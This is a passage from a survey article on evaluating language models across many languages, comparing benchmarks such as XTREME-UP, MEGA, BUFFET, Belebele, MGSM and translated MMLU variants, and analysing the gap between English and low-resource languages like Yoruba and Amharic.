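| Part-of-speech tagging | 67.2 | 80.2 | 87.1 | 92.6 | $73 |
| Parsing | 53.0 | 66.7 | 74.8 | 82.7 | $280 |
| Name recognition | 79.3 | 83.2 | 85.3 | 89.3 | $60 |
| XNLI | 65.9 | 65.9 | 64.9 | 68.2 | $10 |

Training on ten labeled sentences, which a linguist could label in an afternoon, raised tagging accuracy by 13 points, more than researchers usually gained from a new model. The gains were largest in languages where transfer from English had worked worst, such as Korean, where parsing improved by almost 40 points.

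Scores on XNLI hardly improved, and mBERT's fell slightly with 50 or 100 examples. The gains in reading comprehension were in between. Training on questions about ten articles raised the exact-match score on XQuAD from 45.6 to 50.2, at an estimated cost of $30.

Lauscher and colleagues then left out the English stage to measure its contribution. With 1,000 sentences in the target language, mBERT tagged 92.6% of words correctly, the same as with English training first. On XNLI it scored 40.2%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. English examples are valuable for tasks that depend on meaning, where a thousand examples teach the model little, but they add nothing for tagging once someone has labelled a modest amount of text in the target language. Hu and colleagues had likewise got most of the possible gain in tagging from 1,000 sentences, which by these estimates would cost under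 $100 per language to label.

This assumes that someone who knows the language is available to do the labelling. The prices come from earlier annotation projects. Finding and training annotators for a small language could easily cost more than the labelling itself.

### XTREME-UP: eight hours of labelling

Ruder, Clark and colleagues (2023) built the *XTREME-UP* benchmark around scarce data. They call transfer from English alone scientifically interesting but less useful in practice. For each task, a developer gets as many examples in a language as a trained annotator could label in eight hours. Translating a sentence takes about four minutes, so the translation task provides 120 sentences per language. The benchmark sets no limit on data in high-resource languages.

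The limit is loose for some tasks. When the question and passage are in the same language, question answering has an average of 426 examples per language, which would take about 21 hours to label at the paper's estimate of three minutes each. Many of these examples may not have needed new labelling, since the set includes passages without an answer.

The benchmark tests models on 88 languages from classes 1 to 3 of Joshi and colleagues' classification, such as Amharic, Estonian and Kinyarwanda. It leaves out the class with virtually no data. The nine tasks are things that speakers of large languages already do with their phones and computers. They include speech recognition, reading scanned books, suggesting the next word, and converting text between scripts, as when someone types Hindi in Latin letters. Another task is semantic parsing, in which the model turns a request like "wake me at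 8 am" into a command for a virtual assistant. Speech recognition covers 77 languages, but most tasks cover far fewer, and reading scanned books covers only seven.

The benchmark measures how useful a system is to speakers of under-represented languages. It averages its scores over those languages only, so it doesn't measure the gap between them and English.

Ruder and colleagues tested small versions of mT5 and ByT5, which have the same number of parameters. ByT5 processes text as bytes, the units in which computers store characters, while mT5 uses larger tokens. Ruder's team also prompted Flan-PaLM, a generative model with 62 billion parameters, using five examples per task.

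| Task | Training examples per language | mT5 | ByT5 | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition (% character errors) | 2,647 | 8.5 | 8.2 | 23.2 |
| Converting scripts (% character errors) | 120 | 37.6 | 14.6 | 77.4 |
| Word completion (% right in three guesses) | 1,850 | 12.7 | 27.6 | 0.0 |
| Translation from English (character overlap) | 120 | 22.5 | 26.9 | 32.1 |
| Question answering (F1) | 361–426 | 59.7 | 71.4 | 22.9 |
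| Name recognition (F1) | 1,401 | 74.0 | 84.0 | 12.9 |
| Semantic parsing (% exactly right) | 273 | 21.8 | 37.5 | 0.1 |

(Lower is better in the first two rows.)

ByT5 beat mT5 on all seven. The gap was largest on tasks that depend on spelling, such as converting between scripts, but ByT5 also led by 10 points in name recognition and 12 in question answering. The usual way of splitting text into tokens therefore seems to hurt performance in these languages considerably. Even ByT5 had an F1 of only 60.5 on questions about English passages, compared with 82.3 when the question and passage were in the same language. Being able to ask about English passages matters more to people whose language has little text online.

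The best XTREME results came from using existing machine translation systems to create more training data. Ruder and colleagues advise against this because those systems were usually trained on large amounts of translated text, so using one brings in data that the eight-hour limit is supposed to exclude.

Flan-PaLM was about a hundred times larger than the other two models and did worse on everything except translation. It was given only five examples per task, while the others were trained on hundreds, and 22% of its pretraining text was in languages other than English, compared with 94% of theirs. Its score of zero in word completion is also a doubtful measure of language ability, because it completed English words reasonably well with the same method. The results show that fine-tuning a small multilingual model was the better choice for these languages in 2023. They don't show how well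 a large model could do with prompting if it had been trained on more text in these languages.

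## 2022 to 2024: testing generative models by prompting

Between 2022 and 2024, many researchers tested generative models by prompting them, without fine-tuning. XTREME-UP tested Flan-PaLM this way, with five examples in the prompt, and the model did badly. An encoder's score had depended mainly on the language of its training examples and the language of the test. A prompt contains an instruction, usually some solved examples, and the item itself. The tester can write each of these in a different language, and the answer may be in yet another. Newer systems have since overtaken the models described here, but testers still face the same choices of language.

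### One XNLI item, prompted three ways

Ahuja, Diddee and colleagues (2023), in *MEGA*, compared three prompting strategies. All three began with an English instruction to solve natural language inference problems, with True standing for entailment, False for contradiction and Neither for the rest. The table shows how each would present the XNLI item in which "You don't have to stay there" entails "You can leave", if the test were in Spanish. (The Spanish wording and the solved example are illustrative.)

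| Strategy | One of the solved examples | The item to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Monolingual | *El gato duerme.* Question: *El gato está despierto.* True, False, or Neither? False | *No tienes que quedarte ahí.* Question: *Puedes irte.* True, False, or Neither? |
| Zero-shot cross-lingual | The cat is asleep. Question: The cat is awake. True, False, or Neither? False | *No tienes que quedarte ahí.* Question: *Puedes irte.* True, False, or Neither? |
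| Translate-test | The cat is asleep. Question: The cat is awake. True, False, or Neither? False | You don't have to stay there. Question: You can leave. True, False, or Neither? |

The first strategy needs solved examples in Spanish. The second needs them only in English, and the third also needs a translation program.

The language of the solved examples can determine whether the model tries to answer. On XCOPA, the test of cause and effect, GPT-3.5 Turbo often responded to items in Quechua and Haitian Creole by apologising that the premise was "not in a language that I understand" when the examples were in English. It almost never did this when the examples were in the same language as the item.

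Instructions seemed to work better in English. When Ahuja and colleagues machine-translated the instruction into the language of the test, the XNLI average of text-davinci-003, another GPT-3.5 model, fell from 58.3% to 54.4%. On a version of XNLI in Indian languages, it fell from 49.6% to 38.7%. But the machine translations may have been poor instructions, so this is weak evidence that English itself is the better choice.

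An English instruction can also lead the model to answer in English. In *BUFFET* (Asai, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT often wrote reasonable summaries of non-English news articles, but in English. The score counts words shared with a reference summary in the article's language, so ChatGPT scored only 5.4. With translated instructions, its score rose to 11.4.

The wording of the prompt can favour English too. Ahuja and colleagues chose the wording that scored best on English practice items and used it for every language. When they chose the wording separately for Haitian Creole, GPT-3.5 Turbo's XCOPA score rose from 72.0% to 75.6%, but doing the same for Tamil lowered the score slightly.

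### School arithmetic in ten further languages

Reasoning tests also require choosing the language in which the model works through the problem. *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (Shi et al., 2022) introduced Multilingual Grade School Math (MGSM). Professionals translated 250 English word problems, each needing two to eight steps, into Bengali, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Russian, Spanish, Swahili, Telugu and Thai. The translators had to sign a declaration that they would not use machine translation.

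In one sample problem, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three, so he ends up with eleven. A model can give just the number, reason in the language of the problem, or reason in English. The tester can also translate the whole problem into English first. Shi and colleagues tried all four methods with a version of GPT-3 and with PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. They usually gave the models six solved examples in the language of the problem. The averages below exclude English.

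| What the model did | GPT-3, English | GPT-3, other ten | PaLM, English | PaLM, other ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave only the number | 16.0 | 11.3 | 22.0 | 18.3 |
| Reasoned in the problem's language | 53.6 | 23.7 | 62.4 | 46.7 |
| Reasoned in English | 53.6 | 29.2 | 62.4 | 50.1 |
| Solved a machine translation in English | 53.6 | 44.8 | 62.4 | 54.2 |

PaLM's gap to English was about 16, 12 or 8 points, depending on the method. The gap was under 4 points when PaLM gave only the numerical answer, because it could hardly solve the problems in any language. When it reasoned in the language of the problem, PaLM did about as well in Telugu as in French, although it had seen far less Telugu text. GPT-3, using the same method, solved 37.6% of the French problems but only one of the 250 Telugu problems (0.4%).

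Changing the examples in the prompt made as much difference as changing the method. When PaLM reasoned in English, replacing the examples in each language with English ones lowered its average score in languages other than English from 50.1% to 32.0%. In Russian, the score fell from 55.6% to 23.6%. A single set of examples in six languages brought the average back up to 47.8% and helped even in languages not in the set, such as Thai. A low score with English examples could therefore be due to the examples rather than the model's command of the language.

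Shi and colleagues had no fine-tuned encoders to compare with on MGSM, because an encoder can't write out a solution. But on XCOPA, PaLM averaged 89.9% when it reasoned in English, compared with 74.9% for a fine-tuned mT5 and 97.6% for people.

MGSM soon became easy for strong models. *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) lists OpenAI's o3-mini at 89.3% and treats the test as saturated. Smaller models still did better in English than in other languages. In *Best-of-L* (2025), Aya Expanse 8B, a model built for multilingual use, scored 79.6% in English and 63.4% on average. That average excludes Swahili, Telugu and Bengali because multilingual models did poorly in them. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) argues that translation errors and details of the evaluation skew multilingual results, so some of the remaining gap may not come from the models.

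### GPT-4 against the fine-tuned encoders

MEGA covered 70 languages and 16 datasets, including most of the XTREME tasks, so Ahuja and colleagues could compare prompted models with encoders fine-tuned in English. The strongest encoder was TULRv6, the Microsoft model that had led XTREME in 2022. The prompts for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo usually included eight solved examples, or four for reading tasks.

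| Task | mBERT | XLM-R Large | TULRv6 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 65.4 | 79.2 | 88.8 | 62.1 | 75.4 |
| PAWS-X | 81.9 | 86.4 | 93.2 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| XQuAD (F1) | 64.5 | 76.6 | 86.0 | 60.4 | 68.3 |
| MLQA (F1) | 61.4 | 71.6 | 81.0 | 56.1 | 67.2 |
| TyDi QA (F1) | 59.7 | 65.1 | 84.6 | 60.1 | 71.5 |
| Part-of-speech tagging (F1) | 71.9 | 76.2 | 83.0 | 60.2 | 66.6 |
| Name recognition (F1) | 62.2 | 65.2 | 84.7 | 40.3 | 55.5 |

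TULRv6 had the highest score in every row, and GPT-4 beat the much older XLM-R only on TyDi QA. GPT-4 did better on common-sense tests, averaging 89.7% on XCOPA against XLM-R's 69.2% and picking the right ending for 96.5% of short stories in eleven languages. But its XCOPA score in Quechua was only 58.6%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

Scoring below a fine-tuned encoder doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-4 was worse at the languages. On WikiANN, a name recognition test, it scored 49.7 in English, against mBERT's 86.4, but it did better on average in the other languages than in English. A fine-tuned model can learn the quirks of WikiANN's automatic labels from thousands of examples, while a prompted one gets only eight. On PAWS-X, GPT-4 also scored far below mBERT in English, at 76.2% against 94.0%, and its gap between English and the other six languages was less than 4 points.

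XNLI shows the gap better because GPT-4 did reasonably well on it in English. The figures below come from the scores for individual languages.

| Model | English | Average of the other 14 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.2 | 61.1 | 15.1 |
| GPT-4 | 84.9 | 74.7 | 10.2 |
| XLM-R Large | 88.7 | 78.6 | 10.1 |
| TULRv6 | 93.3 | 88.5 | 4.8 |

GPT-4's gap was about the same as that of XLM-R, an encoder from 2019.

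Later in 2023, *MEGAVERSE* (Sanchit Ahuja, Aggarwal and colleagues) extended the comparison to 22 datasets and 83 languages. It added more models, including Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini Pro and the smaller Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma. Among the prompted models, PaLM 2 scored highest on XNLI, slightly ahead of GPT-4, but GPT-4 was best on more datasets overall. TULRv6 still led on XQuAD and TyDi QA. A fine-tuned encoder for Indian languages did best on the Indian version of XNLI, and a specialised translation system clearly beat the prompted models on Indian languages.

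The smaller models had much larger gaps between English and other languages, and Llama 2 scored zero in every language on several datasets. A zero on a test with two or three possible answers suggests that the model failed to produce readable answers. The prompted models also did better on multiple-choice questions than on open questions or summaries, partly because a letter is easier to grade. Several of the tests had probably leaked into the training data, which would inflate the prompted models' scores.

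### BUFFET: the same few examples for everyone

The comparison in MEGA isn't quite fair to either side, since the encoders had large English training sets and the prompted models had examples in the target language. BUFFET, by Asai and colleagues, therefore gives both kinds of model the same small sets of examples in each target language. It has 15 datasets in 54 languages, 36 of them non-Indo-European. Results for each language are averaged over three sets of examples, because the choice of examples can change a score, especially for a prompted model.

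The fine-tuned model was mT5-base, which has 580 million parameters and was also trained on English data where available. Because of the cost, ChatGPT was tested only on a smaller selection of languages and tasks, and the results in both columns come from that selection.

| Task | mT5-base, fine-tuned | ChatGPT, English instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 51.8 | 54.5 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 91.0 | 91.1 |
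| PAWS-X | 77.8 | 68.6 |
| XCOPA | 49.5 | 76.7 |
| XWinograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 48.5 | 73.3 |
| TyDi QA (F1) | 69.5 | 68.1 |
| Name recognition (F1) | 47.8 | 45.4 |
| Writing questions (BLEU) | 12.5 | 21.2 |
| Summarisation (shared words) | 11.8 | 5.4 |

ChatGPT averaged 64.6 on the first seven tasks and mT5-base 61.2. ChatGPT's whole lead came from XCOPA and XWinograd, where there was little English training data and mT5-base did no better than guessing. On the other five, mT5-base was about 2 points ahead, although it is a much smaller model. Prompting worked better where labelled data was scarce in every language, including English, but fine-tuning could still score higher where there was plenty of English data.

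BUFFET's averages exclude English, so they don't show the gap between English and other languages, but both kinds of model did worse in languages with less text. The drop was steeper for ChatGPT. On inference in Aymara, an indigenous language of the Andes, ChatGPT scored only slightly above chance, 13 points below mT5-base. In languages with little text, a few examples in the language helped a great deal. In Hausa, they raised mT5-base's score for recognising names by 30 points compared with training on English alone.

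Adding solved examples to the prompt didn't help every model. mT0, a version of mT5 trained to follow instructions, averaged 56.4 with an instruction alone and 46.3 with examples as well. Asai and colleagues suspect that it had become too specialised for instructions without examples. Giving every model the same prompt may therefore still favour one of them.

### Belebele: reading in 122 language variants

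Most of these datasets cover languages that researchers had already been testing. In *The Belebele Benchmark*, Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues (2023) covered many more with a parallel reading test in 115 languages, seven of them in two scripts. They commissioned 900 four-choice questions about 488 short English passages that had already been translated into many languages. Human translators then put the questions and answers into each language. One passage explains that most insects can fold back their wings, which gives them more small places to hide. The question is what this ability increases. The correct answer is "hiding spaces", and the other options are "food supply", "finding mates" and "flight speed". Four of the researchers tried some of the English questions and got 97.6% right.

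| Model | Method | English | Average elsewhere | Gap | Variants with at least 50% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Prompted, no examples | 87.7 | 50.7 | 37.0 | 44% |
| Llama 2 70B | Prompted, five English examples | 90.9 | 47.7 | 43.2 | 39% |
| XLM-R Large | Fine-tuned in English | 76.2 | 53.8 | 22.4 | 65% |
| XLM-R Large | Fine-tuned on translations | 78.7 | 58.8 | 19.9 | 70% |

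The prompted models were better in English but worse on average across the other languages. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the strongest model in its best 20 languages, but beyond its best 40 or 50 it fell far behind the encoders. It answered at least 70% of questions correctly in 29% of the language variants, compared with 16% for XLM-R fine-tuned in English. A benchmark limited to fifteen widely spoken languages would have shown GPT-3.5 Turbo clearly ahead.

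Guessing would score 25%. With that subtracted from each score, GPT-3.5 Turbo kept about 41% of its English performance in the other languages, and XLM-R fine-tuned in English kept about 56%. This correction is only approximate for a prompted model, which can score below 25% if it fails to name one of the options.

Bandarkar and colleagues tested models on Hindi, Urdu, Bengali, Nepali and Sinhala in both their own scripts and the Latin alphabet. Only Falcon did better on the Latin versions, which the researchers had expected to be easier for models trained mainly on English.

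SIB-200, by Adelani, Liu and colleagues (2024), covers even more languages. *MUG-Eval* (2025) cites it as a test of topic classification in more than 200 languages and dialects. This task is easier than Belebele's because a few keywords can reveal the topic. A good score therefore shows that a model recognises some vocabulary in a language, but not that it can follow a paragraph.

### Why translating into English helped

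When Bandarkar and colleagues machine-translated the Belebele items into English, the average score of Llama 2's chat version across 91 languages rose from 44.1% to 57.1%. Translation helped in 68 of the languages and clearly hurt only in German and Italian. Ahuja and colleagues found some even larger gains from translation, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo's rise from 57.2% to 88.6% at choosing story endings in Burmese.

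The simplest reason is that these models learned mostly from English. English made up about 93% of GPT-3's training text, while translation systems learned from large collections of translated sentences. English also takes fewer tokens. In TyDi QA, the passages in some languages were too long for text-davinci-003, so Ahuja and colleagues used a search program to select a short excerpt from each. The excerpt contained the answer 86% of the time in English but only 6% in Telugu. The model's F1 of 5.8 in Telugu mostly reflects that search. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which could process the whole passage, scored 70.9.

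A translate-test score depends on both the translation program and the model's English, so it doesn't isolate the model's ability in the original language. GPT-3's score on the Telugu arithmetic problems rose from 0.4% to 42.8% when Google Translate put them into English, although the model's knowledge of Telugu had not changed. Shi and colleagues describe reasoning in the original language as the setting that measures whether a model can "both understand and solve the problem" in that language. Most of these tests were also translated from English, so translating them back partly restores the original text. A question first written in Telugu might lose more in translation.

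Translate-test is a fair measure for someone who only wants a working product and may not care which component handles Telugu. The two abilities are also hard to separate completely. When Ahuja and colleagues added explanations to the examples in the story test, GPT-3.5 Turbo often translated the problem into English first without being told to.

The advantage of translation had largely disappeared by GPT-4, except in languages with little text. On the story test, translation raised GPT-4's average only from 96.5% to 97.0%. It lowered the Swahili score from 98.4% to 93.6% but raised the Burmese score from 77.6% to 93.2%.

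### African languages, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) tests models in languages with little text online, which companies rarely do. OpenAI and outside researchers translated ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, into five African languages. The models received no solved examples.

| Language | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
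| English | 80.3 | 89.7 | 93.9 | 94.8 |
| Swahili | 62.1 | 83.5 | 76.9 | 86.5 |
| Hausa | 26.1 | 28.8 | 58.5 | 75.4 |
| Amharic | 6.1 | 27.4 | 42.7 | 71.4 |
| Northern Sotho | 26.9 | 30.0 | 37.4 | 70.0 |
| Yoruba | 27.3 | 31.7 | 43.8 | 65.8 |

(The text of the system card attributes the Amharic scores of 6.1 and 71.4 to Hausa.)

The questions are multiple choice, nearly all with four options, so guessing would score about 25%. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about the same as guessing in three of the languages. Its 6.1% in Amharic is far lower, which suggests that it mostly failed to give a usable answer. GPT-4 was little better outside Swahili. Most of the progress came with GPT-4o, whose average gap with English over the five languages was 21 points, compared with 49 for GPT-4 and 51 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

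The gap had not closed when measured by the ratio of error rates. GPT-4o got 5.2% of the questions wrong in English and 28.6% in Amharic, or 5.5 times as many. For GPT-3.5 Turbo the ratio was 4.8. GPT-4o made far fewer errors in Amharic than GPT-3.5 Turbo did, but errors fell by an even larger proportion in English.

In OpenAI's table for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the gap with English grew between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o from 13.6 to 17.0 points in Swahili and from 25.3 to 30.3 in Yoruba. These figures contradict OpenAI's statement that the gap narrowed in every language on both TruthfulQA and ARC-Easy.

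The researchers also wrote a small reading test, Uhura-Eval, with fluent speakers of Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. GPT-4o scored 59.4% in Hausa and 60.5% in Yoruba, well ahead of GPT-4's 41.9% in both. In Amharic it scored 44.2% against GPT-4's 41.6%, a difference of two questions out of 77. The large Amharic gain on translated science questions may therefore not carry over to reading, though 77 questions are too few to be sure.

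AfroBench covers far more of the continent, with 64 African languages, 15 tasks and 22 datasets. Shikwambane (2026) reports in *How Well Do Large Language Models Understand Your Home Language?* that models do far better in English and that specialised models can beat large general ones in low-resource languages. Shikwambane writes for Lelapa AI, which helped develop AfroBench and sells specialised language tools, so the company has an interest in the second finding. But that finding is consistent with what Asai and colleagues had found with mT5-base in Aymara.

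## Exams in many languages, from GPT-4 to the models of late 2026

AI companies now usually report a model's ability in other languages as its score on a translated exam. The English original is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues published in 2020. It has about 14,000 four-choice questions, many from practice exams on the web, in 57 subjects ranging from elementary mathematics to professional law. On translated versions, the strongest models of late 2026 score almost as well in Yoruba as in English. The gap is still much larger for smaller models.

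### MMLU and its translations

For the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI used a Microsoft program to translate MMLU into 26 languages. GPT-4 scored 85.5% in English, 84.0% in Spanish, 78.5% in Swahili and 62.0% in Telugu. OpenAI pointed out that in 24 of the 26 languages GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 had done in English (70.1%). That comparison shows progress between models, but GPT-4 still scored 23.5 points lower in Telugu than in English. Some of that gap may come from bad machine translation.

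OpenAI later paid professional translators to translate MMLU into 14 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba. Developers usually list this version as MMMLU. *Global MMLU* (Singh et al., 2024) covers 42 languages, including English. It combines professional translations with machine translations, some of which were corrected by speakers of the language. It also labels the questions that depend on knowledge of a particular culture, since MMLU is biased towards Western culture.

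Xuan, Yang and colleagues (2025) built *MMLU-ProX* from a harder English exam, MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question. Guessing therefore scores little more than 10%, compared with 25% on MMLU. Language models translated the questions and experts reviewed the translations. The exam has the same 11,829 questions in all 29 languages.

| Test | Languages | Source of the non-English questions |
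|---|---|---|
| MMLU in the GPT-4 report | 27 | Machine translation |
| MMMLU | 14, plus the English original | Professional translation |
| Global-MMLU | 42 | Professional and machine translation, partly corrected by speakers |
| MMLU-ProX | 29 | Translation by language models, with expert review |
| INCLUDE | 44 | Local exams |
| MILU | 11 | Indian exams |

The first version of MMLU-ProX covered 13 languages. The best models tested answered over 70% of questions correctly in English but only around 40% in Swahili, less than 60% of their English score. After adding more languages and newer models, Xuan and colleagues still found gaps of up to 24.3 points between languages with a lot of available text and languages with little.

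### Yoruba in Anthropic's documentation

Anthropic publishes a table of relative scores for its Claude models and replaces it as new models come out. Yoruba has the lowest score for every model in all three versions below. Haiku is the smallest and cheapest line, followed by Sonnet and Opus, and Fable is the strongest.

| Version of the table | Model | Spanish | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
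| October 2025 | Haiku 3.5 | 94.6 | 72.9 | 64.7 | 46.1 |
| | Sonnet 3.5 v2 | 96.9 | 85.9 | 83.9 | 64.9 |
| | Sonnet 3.7 | 97.6 | 92.4 | 89.2 | 76.7 |
| | Sonnet 4 | 97.5 | 94.4 | 87.1 | 76.4 |
| | Opus 4 | 98.0 | 95.2 | 89.5 | 78.9 |
| June 2026 | Haiku 4.5 | 96.4 | 90.4 | 78.3 | 52.7 |
| | Sonnet 4.5 | 98.2 | 95.4 | 91.1 | 79.7 |
| | Opus 4.1 | 98.1 | 95.7 | 89.8 | 80.3 |
| November 2026 | Haiku 5.5 | 98.1 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 87.0 |
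| | Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0 | 97.2 | 96.9 | 93.6 |
| | Opus 5.5 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 98.3 | 96.3 |
| | Fable 5.2 | 99.8 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 98.5 |

(Scores are percentages of the same model's English score. The June 2026 table also repeats Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, with unchanged figures.)

Yoruba performance made large gains within both model lines, from 46.1% to 87.0% for Haiku and from 78.9% to 96.3% for Opus. The 52-point rise from 46.1% to 98.5% in thirteen months overstates the improvement because it compares the weakest model in the first table with the strongest in the last.

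Some of the improvement may come from changes in the test. Anthropic used OpenAI's professional translations for the October 2025 and June 2026 tables. For the November table, it switched to Global-MMLU and ran every model at its maximum effort setting, which lets the model reason at length before answering. In the older tests, every model reasoned step by step, and all but Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 3.5 v2 used extended thinking, a mode that allows longer reasoning. No model appears in both the June and November tables, so the effect of the switch can't be measured.

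An easier test probably wasn't the main cause of the gains. Between Haiku 4.5 and Haiku 5.5, the relative score rose by 34 points in Yoruba but by less than 2 in Spanish, so the test would have to have become easier specifically in Yoruba. Better translations could have raised the Yoruba score this way, and so could longer reasoning, which can help more where a model makes many mistakes. But the new models also did better in Swahili and Bengali, and it would be surprising if none of this reflected better training.

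The earlier step from Haiku 3.5 to Haiku 4.5 is easier to interpret because the questions stayed the same, although only the newer model used extended thinking. Bengali gained 17.5 points, Swahili 13.6 and Yoruba only 6.6. Most of the improvement in Yoruba came after results in Bengali had nearly caught up with those in English.

Newer models weren't always more even across languages. Sonnet 4 had a lower relative score than Sonnet 3.7 in both Swahili and Yoruba. Sonnet 4 also scored lower in German (94.7%) than in Hindi (95.8%), while Opus 4 scored 97.1% in German. A fault in the test run, such as answers in the wrong format, is a more likely explanation than a weakness in German. A single odd figure in a table like this may therefore be a poor measure of how well a model handles that language.

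Using a smaller, cheaper model lowers scores much more in Yoruba than in Spanish. In November 2026, Haiku 5.5 was 1.7 points behind Fable 5.2 in Spanish and 11.5 points behind in Yoruba. If Haiku 5.5 got 90% of the questions right in English, it would get about 78% right in Yoruba and make more than twice as many errors.

The low scores of older small models also overstate what those models could do, because they include lucky guesses. If Haiku 3.5 got 75% right in English, its Yoruba score, 46.1% of the English one, would mean about 35% right, only 10 points better than guessing. Corrected for guessing, its Yoruba performance would be about a fifth of its English performance. Anthropic nevertheless wrote in both older versions that the model "maintains consistent relative performance across both widely-spoken and lower-resource languages". The November version omits this sentence, though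 its figures support the claim much better.

The November scores exclude questions that went unanswered or that Anthropic's safety filters blocked, up to 1.7% of the total for each score. This is similar in size to Fable 5.2's 1.5% shortfall in Yoruba relative to English. In the worst case, with 1.7% excluded in Yoruba and none in English, counting the exclusions as errors would lower the relative score to 96.8%. The real effect is probably smaller because the filters would tend to block the same questions in every language.

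### Scores from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google DeepMind usually report a single MMMLU average across all languages. Most of the figures below for the larger models come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), a summary of that model's test results from February. The Gemma 4 models have open weights, so anyone can download and run them.

| Model | Developer | MMMLU average |
|---|---|---|
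| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 92.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 91.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 91.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 89.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | OpenAI | 89.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 89.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google DeepMind | 88.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Google DeepMind | 86.3 |
| Gemma 4 12B | Google DeepMind | 83.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Google DeepMind | 76.6 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | Google DeepMind | 67.4 |

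The 31-billion-parameter Gemma was 1.2 points behind GPT-5.2, so by 2026 a fairly small open model could come close to a leading commercial one on this exam. The two smallest Gemma models, with roughly four and two billion active parameters, were 12 and 21 points behind the largest. Google DeepMind doesn't give their English scores for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the drop, if any, is specific to other languages and how much reflects weaker general knowledge.

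Artificial Analysis' *Multilingual AI Model Benchmark*, an independent comparison, lists English scores separately. It uses a short version of Global-MMLU and reports scores in whole numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 95 in English and 93 on average, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 95 and 92, and the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash scored 95 and 91. Since the three models have the same rounded English score, most of the difference between their averages comes from other languages. GPT-5 scored 93 in French and 91 in Hindi.

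Gemini 3.1 Pro's 2-point gap means that it makes 7 errors per 100 questions on average across languages and 5 in English, a ratio of 1.4. Because of rounding, the true ratio could be from about 1.2 to 1.7. The short version has only about 400 questions per language, so a score of 93 in one language has a margin of error of roughly 2.5 points either way. GPT-5's lower score in Hindi than in French could therefore be due to chance.

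Anthropic's larger test, with about 14,000 questions per language, gives more precise results. At an English score near 95%, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than half a point. Fable 5.2's shortfall would be about 1.4 points in Yoruba, which is unlikely to be noise, and about 0.2 points in Spanish, which could easily be noise.

### INCLUDE and MILU: exams written locally

All of these scores come from questions first written in English. A model might do well on them because it knows the material from English text and reads translations well. Exams from places where people speak the tested languages are a useful check on this.

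Romanou and colleagues (2024) collected the questions in *INCLUDE* from local exams in 44 languages, including school, university and professional exams and driving licence tests. *MILU* (Verma and colleagues, 2024) is a similar benchmark for India, with questions in ten Indian languages and English. It covers science and mathematics as well as subjects such as local history, festivals and law.

GPT-4o, the strongest model when both tests came out, scored in the high seventies on INCLUDE and a little over 70% on MILU. Two years later, Anthropic reported 90.5% on INCLUDE and 92.9% on MILU for Claude Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer safety restrictions. Scores have therefore risen on untranslated exams as well as translated ones, which makes the progress harder to dismiss as a product of translation.

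Neither test cleanly measures the gap between English and other languages. INCLUDE has no English questions. MILU has some, but they aren't the same as the questions in the Indian languages, and Anthropic reports only the average over all eleven languages.

Mythos 5 scored 93.2% on Global-MMLU, 2.7 points higher than on INCLUDE, even though Global-MMLU includes Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa and INCLUDE has none of them. The two averages don't show whether the model did worse on INCLUDE because the local questions require knowledge it lacks, are simply harder, or contain more errors.

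Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results only for Global-MMLU and MILU, and omits the test on which Mythos 5 had scored lowest.

| Model | Global-MMLU, 42 languages | MILU, 11 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.0 | 93.0 |
| Fable 5 | 93.6 | 92.9 |
| Opus 5 | 92.5 | 92.1 |
| Sonnet 5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |

Sonnet 5 trails Fable 5.1 by 5 points on Global-MMLU but by less than 4 on MILU. This is probably because Global-MMLU includes African languages with little text, and the November documentation shows that smaller models lose the most in such languages.

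### What the averages hide

A model can average 94.0% over 42 languages and still have a serious weakness in one of them. If it scored 74% in one language and 94.5% in each of the others, its average would be 94.0%. Anthropic's documentation gives separate scores for only fifteen of the languages, including English. Igbo and Chichewa aren't among them, so a speaker of either can't tell from the published figures how well the models do in that language.

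The older documentation shows how misleading an average can be. Across the 14 languages besides English, Haiku 4.5 kept an average of 90% of its English score, but it kept barely half of it in Yoruba. For Opus 4.1, the average is 95.5% and the Yoruba score is 80.3%. Most of the 14 languages have a great deal of text available and similar scores, so they largely determine the average.

Small differences between averages also mean little. Fable 5.1 leads Fable 5 by 0.4 points on Global-MMLU, but Anthropic's two results for the previous model differ by the same amount, with 93.2% for Mythos 5 and 93.6% for Fable 5. Those two versions have different safety filters, and Anthropic limited the length of Mythos 5's responses in the earlier test. Anthropic ran Global-MMLU once per model, whereas it averaged five runs for MILU.

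### How close the scores are to the maximum

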